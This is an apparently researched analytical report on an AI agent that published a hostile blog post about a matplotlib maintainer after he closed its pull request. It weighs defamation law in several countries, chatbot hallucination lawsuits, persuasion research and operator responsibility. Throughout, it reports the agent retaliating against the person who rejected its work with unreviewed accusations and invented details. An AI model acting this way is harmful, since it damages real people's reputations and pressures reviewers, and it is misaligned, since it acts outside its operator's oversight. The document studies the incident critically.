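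The damages a claimant can recover also depend on the defendant's fault. Under *Gertz*, a private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation and distress as well as lost income. A jury may presume damage or award punitive damages only if the claimant proves actual malice.

### England and Germany

English law is generally more favourable to claimants once they meet the initial threshold. German law combines a general right of personality with specific criminal offences, rather than having a single wrong called defamation.

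| | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove truth or falsity | Usually the claimant | The defendant | Usually the defendant, if the claim harms a reputation |
| Fault | At least negligence, and actual malice for public figures | None | None for an order to stop, but intent or negligence for damages |
| Damage | Actual injury, unless there was actual malice | Serious harm to reputation | A serious violation, for money to compensate injured feelings |
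| Harsh opinion | Protected unless it implies false facts | Protected if an honest person could have held it | Usually protected unless it is mere abuse |

In England, section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013* makes a statement defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual effect, not just on how bad the words sound. Shambaugh could point to the commenters who sided with the agent. The defendant could reply that most didn't, and that many people thought better of Shambaugh afterwards.

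A defendant can then rely on the defence of truth, and needs to prove only what Oxford University Press's *Annotated Statute Defamation Act 2013* calls the "sting" of the accusation. Alternatively, the defendant can rely on honest opinion if the statement was an opinion and indicated its basis at least in general terms, and if an honest person could have held that opinion on facts that existed at the time. This defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

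That last rule is a problem for an operator who never read the agent's post, because they can hardly have held the opinion that Shambaugh was insecure. A special rule covers publishing another person's opinion, but it assumes that the author is a person. The public-interest defence raises a similar problem because it requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. These defences may therefore give such an operator little protection. Shambaugh, who lives in the United States, would probably struggle to sue in England anyway. If the operator lives outside the UK, the 2013 Act requires England and Wales to be clearly the most appropriate place for the case.

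German courts first ask whether a statement is a factual claim or a value judgement. They weigh value judgements against the target's right of personality, and usually protect them unless they are abusive criticism, meaning criticism intended to disparage a person rather than argue a point. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" would probably be protected, because it is part of a real argument about who may contribute code. The German Criminal Code also punishes insult, even if only the target reads it, and spreading a degrading factual claim that nobody can prove true. Both offences require intent, but a civil order against repeating a false claim does not, so it is a promising remedy when an agent wrote the claim and its operator says they knew nothing about it.

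### Sorting the post's claims

Six phrases from the post, quoted on The Shamblog, show that defamation law treats some parts of it differently from others. The categories are judgements, and a court might disagree with them.

| Words in the post | Category | What a court would consider |
|---|---|---|
| "He closed my PR" | Provable fact | It is true |
| "He hid comments from other bots" | Provable fact | GitHub's records should show whether he did |
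| "Not because it broke anything" | Provable fact | The version he closed had passed its tests |
| "based on prejudice" | Opinion on disclosed facts | The disclosed facts leave out the reason for the rule |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion on disclosed facts, but close to the line | The agent is guessing at a motive, though it sounds certain |
| "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" | Opinion that may imply undisclosed facts | Readers may infer that he regularly shuts people out |

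The claim about hidden comments is the easiest to check, but even if it were false, it would add little to a defamation case by Shambaugh. Maintainers hide comments for many reasons, and few people would think less of him for it. The claim that the code broke nothing is harder to assess. It gives readers too favourable an impression of the code, since by Rathbun's own account the first version had failed its tests. But that impression affects Shambaugh only by making a technical reason for the rejection seem less likely, and prejudice more likely.

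The charge of prejudice is more serious. *When Words Become Legal Weapons* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) considers a related question, whether calling somebody a racist is an allegation of fact or opinion. American courts usually treat such a label as opinion unless it implies particular conduct. Here the agent specified the conduct, which was closing the request because an AI had submitted it. A reader can accept that this happened and still think it was reasonable.

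"Insecurity" is harder to classify because a motive can be a fact. The English judge Lord Justice Bowen said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. A diary entry in which Shambaugh admitted to fearing for his job would be strong evidence for the agent's claim. But the agent had no such entry, and it introduced the passage with "Here's what I think actually happened". Most readers would probably take what followed as a theory.

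For most purposes in American defamation law, it doesn't matter whether a language model can think. The Supreme Court observed in *Milkovich* that "I think Jones lied" can be false because the speaker doesn't think so or because Jones didn't lie. A defamation claim ordinarily depends on whether Jones lied.

"Gatekeepers" comes closest to implying undisclosed facts, because it suggests a habit and the agent described only one dispute. But the word is so loose that a defamation claim based on it alone would be weak.

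Shambaugh mentioned hallucinated details twice but did not list them, and none of the six phrases is obviously one of them. Those details could be the strongest part of a defamation claim or no use at all, depending on what they were. An invented earlier occasion on which he drove away a newcomer would be a false and damaging statement of fact, but a wrong date for one of his contributions would not matter.

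### The arguments on each side

Shambaugh's best argument is that the agent didn't tell readers that he had reserved the task for beginners, or that the project wanted a person who could explain each change. He had also found the speed-up himself and left the work to somebody else, which is evidence against the theory that he feared competition. A reader who knew only the agent's version could easily conclude that he had abused his position out of bias. Under *Milkovich*, calling that conclusion an opinion would not excuse the omission. The Ohio newspaper in that case lost in the Supreme Court even though the columnist's photograph and initials above the column marked it as one man's view.

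The best defence is that Milkovich was accused of perjury, a crime that a court could check for by comparing his testimony at two hearings, whereas no transcript could show whether Shambaugh was insecure. The agent also gave its reasons, signalled that it was speculating, and wrote about a request that anyone could look up. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Milkovich*, would have protected even the accusation of lying, because he thought readers could see that the columnist was guessing. Shambaugh unintentionally helped this argument when he wrote that anyone who found the post would be confused, but would hopefully ask him about it or read the discussion on GitHub.

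Some defendants might cite *Walters v. OpenAI*. As Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, a Georgia court decided that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist using the chatbot would not have taken its output as fact. That reasoning applies poorly to a finished article on a public website, particularly if readers don't realise that a machine wrote it.

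Judging by the passages quoted publicly, the defence seems stronger in an American court, mainly because the worst accusations are so hard to prove false. A specific invented fact could easily reverse this. Little time is left to bring a defamation claim, because Colorado, where Shambaugh lives, and England both normally allow only a year, and the post dates from 11 February 2026.

### Whether a volunteer maintainer is a public figure

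If Shambaugh is a public figure, he has to prove actual malice. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court described two main kinds of public figure. A few people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes. Limited-purpose public figures are more common. They have "thrust themselves to the forefront" of a particular controversy to influence its outcome. The Court thought someone could also become a public figure involuntarily, but that this must be exceedingly rare.

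A defendant could argue that whether open-source projects should accept AI-written code was already a public controversy, and that Shambaugh had taken a side. Techdirt describes him as openly questioning whether such code belongs in these projects. He also had authority over widely used software. But applying a project's rule to one request is a small act compared with campaigning for the rule. Elmer Gertz was a well-known lawyer who had served on city committees and represented a family in a much-publicised dispute, but the Court still considered him a private person, partly because he had not discussed the case with the press.

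A defendant also cannot rely on fame that the attack created, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people accused of defamation cannot turn their target into a public figure by their own conduct. According to the interview in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, the worldwide attention began with the agent's post, so Shambaugh would most likely count as a private person in a suit over that post. If an agent attacked him today over his views on AI agents, the defendant would have a better argument that he is a public figure, since he has now written four widely read posts on the subject and given interviews.

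One of the Court's reasons for the distinction was that private people need more protection because they have fewer ways to answer back. That reason fits Shambaugh less well, since he answered within a day and reporters called him. Most volunteer maintainers could not count on that, and the Court also remarked that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

Being a private person may help Shambaugh less in Colorado than it would in most states. Techdirt places him in the Denver area, and the Colorado Supreme Court held in *Walker v. Colorado Springs Sun* (1975) that, on subjects of public or general concern, even a private claimant must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. AI contributions to widely used software would probably count as a public concern, though a court might treat an agent's blog differently from the newspaper in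 *Walker*.

Whether the court applies a negligence or an actual malice standard could decide the case. Under negligence, the question would be whether a careful person would let an agent publish unchecked articles about real people. Under actual malice, Shambaugh would need evidence that somebody knew the accusations were false or seriously doubted them, and failing to investigate is not enough on its own.

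### Harm that defamation law leaves out

A defamation claim fails in America and England if the statement is true, however cruel it is. Shambaugh worries about people who reuse usernames across websites without realising that an AI system could connect them. Suppose an agent matched a maintainer to an old anonymous account where they had discussed a mental illness, and published the connection after a rejection. If the post were accurate, the maintainer would have to rely on privacy law instead, such as the American claim for publicising private facts or the English one for misuse of private information.

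Many American states also let people sue for false light, which means widely publicising a misleading picture of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The claim covers some falsehoods that embarrass a person without lowering anyone's opinion of them. The Colorado Supreme Court refused to recognise false light in *Denver Publishing Co. v. Bueno* (2002), partly because it overlaps so much with defamation, so the claim is unavailable there even for a misleading post that it would otherwise fit.

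Harassment depends more on repetition than on truth. A reader commenting on The Shamblog said she had deleted a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots with her personal information and had them send her insults. Insults like these can do harm without making any factual claim. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which normally means at least two occasions. The matplotlib agent's two hostile posts on the same day are closer to a course of conduct than a single article would be, but they are probably not oppressive enough to count as harassment. In the United States, the First Amendment limits claims for emotional distress by protecting even vicious satire of public figures if nobody could reasonably take it as fact.

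Europe's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires a legal basis for collecting and combining information about an identifiable person, and it lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data. An agent that searches the web for material on a maintainer might break these rules even if it publishes nothing. The United States has no general equivalent of this regulation.

A careful agent could also do a lot of damage without breaking any of these laws. It could truthfully write that Shambaugh closed its request without reviewing the code and that he had contributed similar improvements himself, then say that, in its opinion, this was prejudice. A recruiter who searched for his name and read only the headline might still move on to the next candidate.

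## False chatbot answers and published attacks compared

No court has ruled on the matplotlib post, but several have ruled on false chatbot answers, meaning untrue statements about real people that a chatbot or AI search tool makes in reply to a question. These cases are the closest precedents for a published attack, though imperfect ones, because a chatbot's answer usually reaches people in a different way and with different warnings.

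### Walters v. OpenAI

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the radio host Mark Walters's case against OpenAI as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT summarised the complaint accurately when Riehl pasted in parts of its text. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it told him that the complaint accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement, and it identified the treasurer as Walters. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that none of this was in the complaint.

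A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document, and he admitted he knew the answer was false. According to an OpenAI court filing, a line below the text box also warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to invent things. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. The court also considered him a public figure on gun rights, so he would have needed to prove actual malice. Walters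 admitted that the answer had done him no damage, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, calls the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. Goldman noted that if warnings alone defeat a claim, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. He also worried that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard that courts will use to judge whether it took enough care. A claimant whose customers had believed a false answer would have a much stronger case than Walters.

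### Starbuck v. Meta and Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped the case. Particle News' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes* reports that he settled it in August 2025 and went on to advise Meta on AI. Both accounts can be true, since claimants normally drop a case after settling it. Either way, no court decided whether Meta was liable.

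Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape, a criminal conviction for assault, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and shooting a man in the leg. He says the tools also invented the sources they cited. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

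On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) wrote that a claim survives at this stage in Delaware if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. She therefore had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true.

As evidence that others had seen the statements, Starbuck said that two people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also alleged that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the AI on this point while arguing that it constantly lied about him. Adams replied that the figure might be accurate. That was probably right procedurally, but a chatbot ordinarily has no access to its conversations with other people, so the figure may well be made up.

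The parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. He must also prove it of the particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements, since a company has no state of mind of its own. He relies on several pieces of evidence:

- Google's AI allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics its executives dislike.
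- He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and exchanged emails with a Google employee who tried to help and then resigned.
- He wrote to Google in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements.

The letters are potentially his best evidence, because they could show that somebody at Google knew about the problem and did nothing. But neither side gave the court copies, so it is unclear which accusations they contained. Google argued that its lawyers are not the people responsible for what its AI produces, but Adams was not willing to assume that at this stage. The alleged admission is much weaker evidence, for the same reason as the figure of 2.8 million users.

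Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. The Georgia court decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown her what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require that a reader believed the statement. Nobody at OpenAI had any reason to expect a false answer about Walters, while Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Google.

The 22 statements all date from 2025, and Adams treated 2023 answers from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, only as possible evidence of what Google knew. But according to Particle News, Google first responded publicly that most of the examples came from Bard errors it had addressed in 2023. Google also said it couldn't reproduce many of the answers in its consumer products. Claims Journal also describes the case as being about Bard.

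### Wolf River Electric and Keene

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the case with the clearest financial harm. In late 2024 it noticed that more customers than usual were cancelling contracts. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River blamed Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results, and sued in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to state court, where it was still pending in late 2025. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who apparently believed the false statement and acted on it. It will also argue that it is a private figure and needs to prove only negligence.

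James Keene's case is similar but concerns an individual. Keene went undercover in a prison for the FBI to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google said in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, and cited Wikipedia, which did not say so. Google also allegedly said that he had murdered three women. In June 2026 an AI Overview allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence there, so the system may have confused the two men. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements continued into late September, long after he had told Google about them.

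### The Holmen complaint

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private person in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more frightening because anyone who knew those details might have believed the rest.

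In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint relies on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate, rather than on defamation law, and so avoids some of the obstacles that Walters faced. Noyb argued that OpenAI had broken the law whether or not anybody else had seen the answer, and that a small warning about possible mistakes did not change this. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but noyb feared that the false information might remain inside the model. The complaint was still pending in 2025.

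### German judgments

German courts have gone further than American ones. LG Hamburg (2025), an order from the city's regional court, concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025, Grok's public account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning group, which denies receiving any. The court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. It held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account, and that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that xAI had to prove the claim was true and did not try to.

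LG München I (2026) is a Munich regional court case about Google's AI Overviews. When someone typed in the name of a publishing business, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview that followed began with "Yes" and included the claim that the business was known for dubious practices. It cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and Google's automatic reply sent them to an online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information.

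On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. German law normally protects a search engine from liability until somebody notifies it of an obvious legal violation. The court held that this protection does not apply here because the summary is Google's own statement. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the main reasons: the summary used its own wording, it included claims found in no source, and victims had no other remedy. The two companies could not have sued the law firm, for example, because its article had not accused them of anything.

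*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. Many people read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page, and German law already holds publishers responsible for headlines that make sense on their own. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every summary against its sources.

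The ruling is not final. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court took a different approach in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin court thought users would see those texts as search results, largely because every statement matched a linked source. The difference may depend on whether the AI added something of its own. On that test, an agent's article would be the clearest case of an original statement, although a court would still have to decide whose statement it was.

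### Comparing the two harms

The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions to nearly every entry.

| | False chatbot answer | Published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompts the statement | The person who asks | The operator, or nobody |
| How many see it | Often one person, but thousands for a popular search | Anyone who finds the page, which may be nobody |
| Whether it singles out a named person | Only if somebody asks about them or the model confuses them with someone else | Yes, usually because of something they did |
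| Research and selection of sources | A search for relevant pages, or none at all | Sometimes a search for damaging material |
| Warnings | Usually a general notice about mistakes | Usually none |
| Stable copy | Usually only a chat log or screenshot | A page with a fixed address, and often copies |
| Who can correct it | The company, though the error may return | The operator, the agent or the host |
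| How the target finds out | By asking, or from someone who saw it | From a link, a search or an acquaintance |

A false chatbot answer can do more harm than a published attack, even with far fewer readers. Chatbot answers reach people one at a time, but those people have often asked about the person concerned, perhaps because they are deciding whether to hire them. Suppose 20 employers ask a chatbot about an applicant, and it falsely tells five of them that the applicant has a criminal conviction. Those five answers could damage the applicant's career more than a hostile blog post read by 50,000 people who will never meet the applicant.

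A published attack is clearly worse in that the agent researches its target and selects material to use against them. MJ Rathbun based its charge of hypocrisy on Shambaugh's real contributions. That makes an attack harder to dismiss, because a reader who checks some of the claims will find that they are true. ChatGPT didn't look into Walters's past for something to use against him, and it would probably have made the embezzlement claim about anyone whose name fitted the summary. False chatbot answers can also include accurate details, as the one about Holmen did, but those details made the answer plausible and weren't part of a case against him.

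Warnings that AI-generated text may be false protect companies more reliably than they protect the people the text is about. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, but the LG München I judges found that the summary in their case contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The matplotlib post had no such warning either. Readers could learn from the rest of the website that an AI agent ran it, but they could know this without realizing that the accusations might be invented.

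Most false chatbot answers disappear when the user closes the conversation, which limits the damage but also makes them hard to prove. Google could say that it was unable to reproduce many of Starbuck's examples. In Munich, the publishers relied on a printout and on emails with copies of the summaries attached. Shambaugh, by contrast, could link to the article about him. But search engines and other AI systems can also find a published page and repeat its claims long after it was written.

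A published article is in principle easier to correct than a chatbot's answer, because someone can add a note to it or take it down. A chatbot's maker can block an answer, but the model may later produce the same accusation in different words. SKW Schwarz points out that this is why the Munich court thought Google might repeat the claims, even though the original summary no longer appeared. Holmen and Keene have a similar worry. But someone falsely accused by a chatbot can always complain to a company, while for several days Shambaugh had nobody to write to except an agent and an anonymous operator.

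Targets often learn late and by chance that a chatbot has given false answers about them. Wolf River found out when it asked customers why they had left. Someone whose job application failed because of a false answer might never hear the reason. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, posted the link to its attack where Shambaugh was bound to see it, which made the attack more unpleasant but allowed him to respond within a day. An agent that meant only to punish would have no reason to tell its target about the attack.

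An attack that follows a decision can discourage the target and onlookers from making similar decisions. A false chatbot answer is rarely a response to anything the target did, so people generally can't avoid one by behaving differently. Starbuck alleges otherwise, but his evidence for deliberate bias is weak so far.

### Cases in between

An AI Overview answers a user's question, but its effect can be very close to that of publication. In Munich, Google's search box suggested the word "scam", so the question was only partly the user's. If 5,000 people search for a company and receive a similar accusation, the company is in much the same position as someone accused by a newspaper, except that there is no published copy of the accusation. However, no one researched the company in order to hurt it, and its owners need not fear another accusation each time they refuse a request.

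Grok's reply about Campact is even closer to a published attack. One user prompted it, but it appeared publicly at a fixed web address and remained there seven weeks later, when the court issued its order. The court therefore needed no new theory about chatbots and treated the reply as a post by the account's owner. The same reasoning would naturally apply to an agent that posts from an account in its operator's name. In the matplotlib case, however, the account was in the agent's name and the operator was anonymous.

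If a user copies a chatbot's false answer into a post, the harm then comes from something a person published. Riehl did not publish the embezzlement story. If he had, there would have been readers who believed it and a stable copy of it, and Walters would have had a second possible defendant. OpenAI's terms told users to check the chatbot's output and take "ultimate responsibility" for anything they published, according to OpenAI's filing. Such terms may settle matters between OpenAI and its users, but they can't bind a target who never agreed to them.

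Ars Technica published invented quotations in an article about Shambaugh. The Shamblog suggests that a journalist may have asked a chatbot for quotations, and that it made some up because Shambaugh's site blocks AI systems from reading it. Readers saw the quotations in a trusted outlet with no warning, so they had most of the features of a published attack except hostility. The editors took the article down within days, which shows the advantage of having an identifiable publisher that cares about its reputation.

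These examples suggest that cases should be sorted by whether the statement stays public, whether somebody searched for material against the target, and whether an identifiable party can withdraw the statement. These differences matter more than the type of software involved.

### What readers believed

There is very little evidence about how the matplotlib post affected its readers. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of comments sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post directly, and he took this as a sign that the post had been effective.

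The estimate covers only the comments he happened to see in about the first two days, before the operator came forward. It also counts comments rather than readers, and most readers never comment. If readers who sided with the agent were three times as likely to comment as the others, a quarter of the comments would mean that only 10% of readers sided with it. If they were a third as likely, it would mean that 50% did. Some comments may also have come from bots, or from the same people posting in several places.

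People could also side with the agent without believing its accusations, since many programmers already thought that only the quality of code should matter. The reader of The Shamblog who would have preferred a technical rejection called the agent a victim, which doesn't require believing that Shambaugh was insecure. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* turned Shambaugh's estimate into a heading saying that about a quarter of commenters "believe the agent", a stronger claim than he made.

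Reading the post directly may have led people to side with the agent, but the link may partly reflect who was reading. A person who shares the agent's post without any context may already sympathise with it, and so may their followers. Nobody seems to have separated these effects by showing randomly chosen people the agent's post, Shambaugh's account, both or neither, and then asking what they think of him.

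### How persuasive machine-written text is

Experiments on other subjects suggest that such a post could change minds. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues gave Americans either a propaganda article from a covert foreign campaign or one GPT-3 had written on the same theme. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the models that run agents now, so the gap between human and machine propaganda may well have closed.

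Personal information may help too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that weren't tied. But those facts were about the person GPT-4 was trying to persuade, while MJ Rathbun used personal information about the person it was attacking. A post about Shambaugh's past could instead be convincing because it contains facts that readers can check.

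Telling readers that a machine wrote an attack may not make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos and colleagues found that AI-written policy arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Labelling the arguments as AI-written made no significant difference, even though most people believed the label. All these experiments used political topics, and people may be more sceptical of an accusation against a stranger, or less sceptical because they have no earlier opinion to defend. It is reasonable to expect from these results that a fluent attack will persuade some readers, but they don't show how many.

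### How far corrections undo an accusation

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of the effect, with more than 6,500 participants, and found that corrections on average remove most, but not quite all, of the influence of misinformation.

The findings on accusations against people are mixed. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson had participants read a damaging claim about a fictional politician, followed by a correction. Most accepted the correction, yet they still liked him less than people who had never seen the claim. She suggests that readers may reason that there must have been some cause for the accusation. Ecker and Rodricks found in *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020) that a clear retraction left no lasting effect on how people said they judged the accused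 person. Perhaps the results differ because politicians attract suspicion more easily. Some effect may also persist that people don't report.

Corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with a true one. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet full of paint and gas cylinders, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint, but far fewer did so when they also learned that investigators had found signs of arson. Shambaugh's reply offered a true explanation too: he denied that he was prejudiced and explained why the project reserved easy tasks for beginners. Someone whom a chatbot accuses of an invented murder is worse off, because they can only deny it.

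In the experiments, however, everyone in the correction group saw the correction. Suppose 1,000 people read an attack and 400 of them believe it. If 30% of the believers later see a correction and it convinces 80% of those, 304 people still believe the attack. Even a perfectly convincing correction would leave 280 believers. Showing the correction to more people would help much more than wording it better. Shambaugh's reply reached exceptionally many people because the story became international news. Other targets might do better to leave an obscure attack unanswered, since replying could bring it to readers who would never have seen it.

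Refuting an attack also takes longer than producing one. Shambaugh cited the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the idea that checking every claim takes an impossible amount of work. A chatbot's false answer is usually short and specific, so one document may disprove it, but anyone refuting an article that mixes real contributions with guesses about motive has to address each claim separately.

### Pressure on volunteers

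An attack can do harm even if nobody believes it, because the target may want to avoid another one. Open-source maintainers are particularly exposed to this because part of their work is rejecting contributions in public, under their own names. Many of them are also unpaid. Writing about the case, Willison called reviewing pull requests a "thankless task". The Wikipedia editors who blocked the agent Tom were doing similar work.

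Maintainers faced hostility long before agents existed. Miller and colleagues (2022) studied 100 toxic discussions on GitHub and found that many involved users who felt entitled to a maintainer's time or were angry that the software didn't do what they wanted. Such pressure has also had serious consequences. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that the lone maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, was too slow, even though he had mentioned problems with his mental health. He gave more responsibility to a helpful contributor, who later inserted a backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. A programmer discovered it by chance in March 2024.

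Agents could make such pressure more common, because they don't get tired or embarrassed and they can look up a different weakness for every target. People who make many decisions would notice even a low rate of attacks. If one in every thousand rejections led to an attack (an invented figure), a maintainer who rejected 200 requests from agents in a year would have about an 18% chance of being attacked. They could avoid that risk by merging mediocre changes instead of rejecting them.

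There is no good evidence yet that maintainers have become more lenient because they fear such attacks. Matplotlib made its rules stricter, and the publicity brought Shambaugh a good deal of support. But he could explain himself well, colleagues backed him in the thread, and most programmers could see that the accusations were exaggerated. A volunteer who runs a small project alone might find it easier to merge the code or give up the project. Such decisions would be hard to detect, since people are unlikely to say publicly that they accepted a change because they were afraid of what an agent might write.

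## Responsibility of the operator and the developers

Moral responsibility for a published attack, legal liability for it and the power to stop the agent may belong to different people. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame and who owes the target an apology or a correction. Legal liability is about whom a court would order to pay or to withdraw the statement. Anyone who can switch the agent off, cut off its access or delete what it wrote has the power to stop it. For example, GitHub could have removed the matplotlib post without being at fault for it, and an operator can be plainly at fault but out of a court's reach because nobody knows their name.

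| | Possible grounds for blame | Most likely legal claim | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Told the agent to blog, didn't read the posts and left it running | Defamation, based on carelessness or on leaving the post up | The agent, its accounts and the post |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that would write the attack | Negligent design | The operator's use of its own model |
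| Authors of OpenClaw | Released software that can publish without approval | Negligent or defective design | Future versions, but not copies already running |

### The operator's defence

The operator's statement about the matplotlib post contains most of a defence. Set out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. The operator did not order the post.
2. They did not read it before the agent published it.
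3. They could not have foreseen it.
4. A person is to blame for a harm only if they ordered it, knew about it in time to prevent it, or should have foreseen it.
5. So the operator is not to blame.

The operator's denial that they ordered the attack is probably true, but their other instructions matter too. They had told the agent to blog often and to document its engagement on GitHub. The Shamblog quotes the operator as saying that when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". This left the agent to decide how to treat a real person when the operator could have decided, though it was not an order to attack anyone.

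If the operator didn't read the post before it was published, that was because they had set up the agent to post without their review. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. He doesn't know he is doing harm, but he is to blame for not knowing. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. Either way, ignorance is a weak excuse for someone who could easily have found out, as the operator could have by telling the agent to save its posts as drafts.

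Nobody could have predicted this particular article about Scott Shambaugh's insecurity. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, the agent's post from the day before was mild, and much of the persona file seems to come from OpenClaw's own guide. But by early 2026 it was common knowledge that language models invent facts, so an operator who gives one a blog and tells it to have strong opinions, push back and call things out should expect it to publish something false or unfair about somebody eventually.

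In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) applies tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to four incidents, including the matplotlib post. Yao accepts that failures of this general type are foreseeable even when the details are not, and that this is enough to establish some duty of care. It doesn't settle how to divide the fault between the operator and the companies involved.

MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which shows that they were willing to take precautions when the loss would have been theirs. The newsletter thinkingaides argues that it also shows they understood the danger and protected themselves "while leaving everyone else exposed". This is only partly convincing, because isolation is standard advice for running OpenClaw, and someone can worry about losing their own files without thinking about a stranger's reputation. Yao describes another case, in which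 Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed overnight to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Heyneman ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros, which gives him good reason to be more careful next time, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator paid nothing for the harm to Shambaugh.

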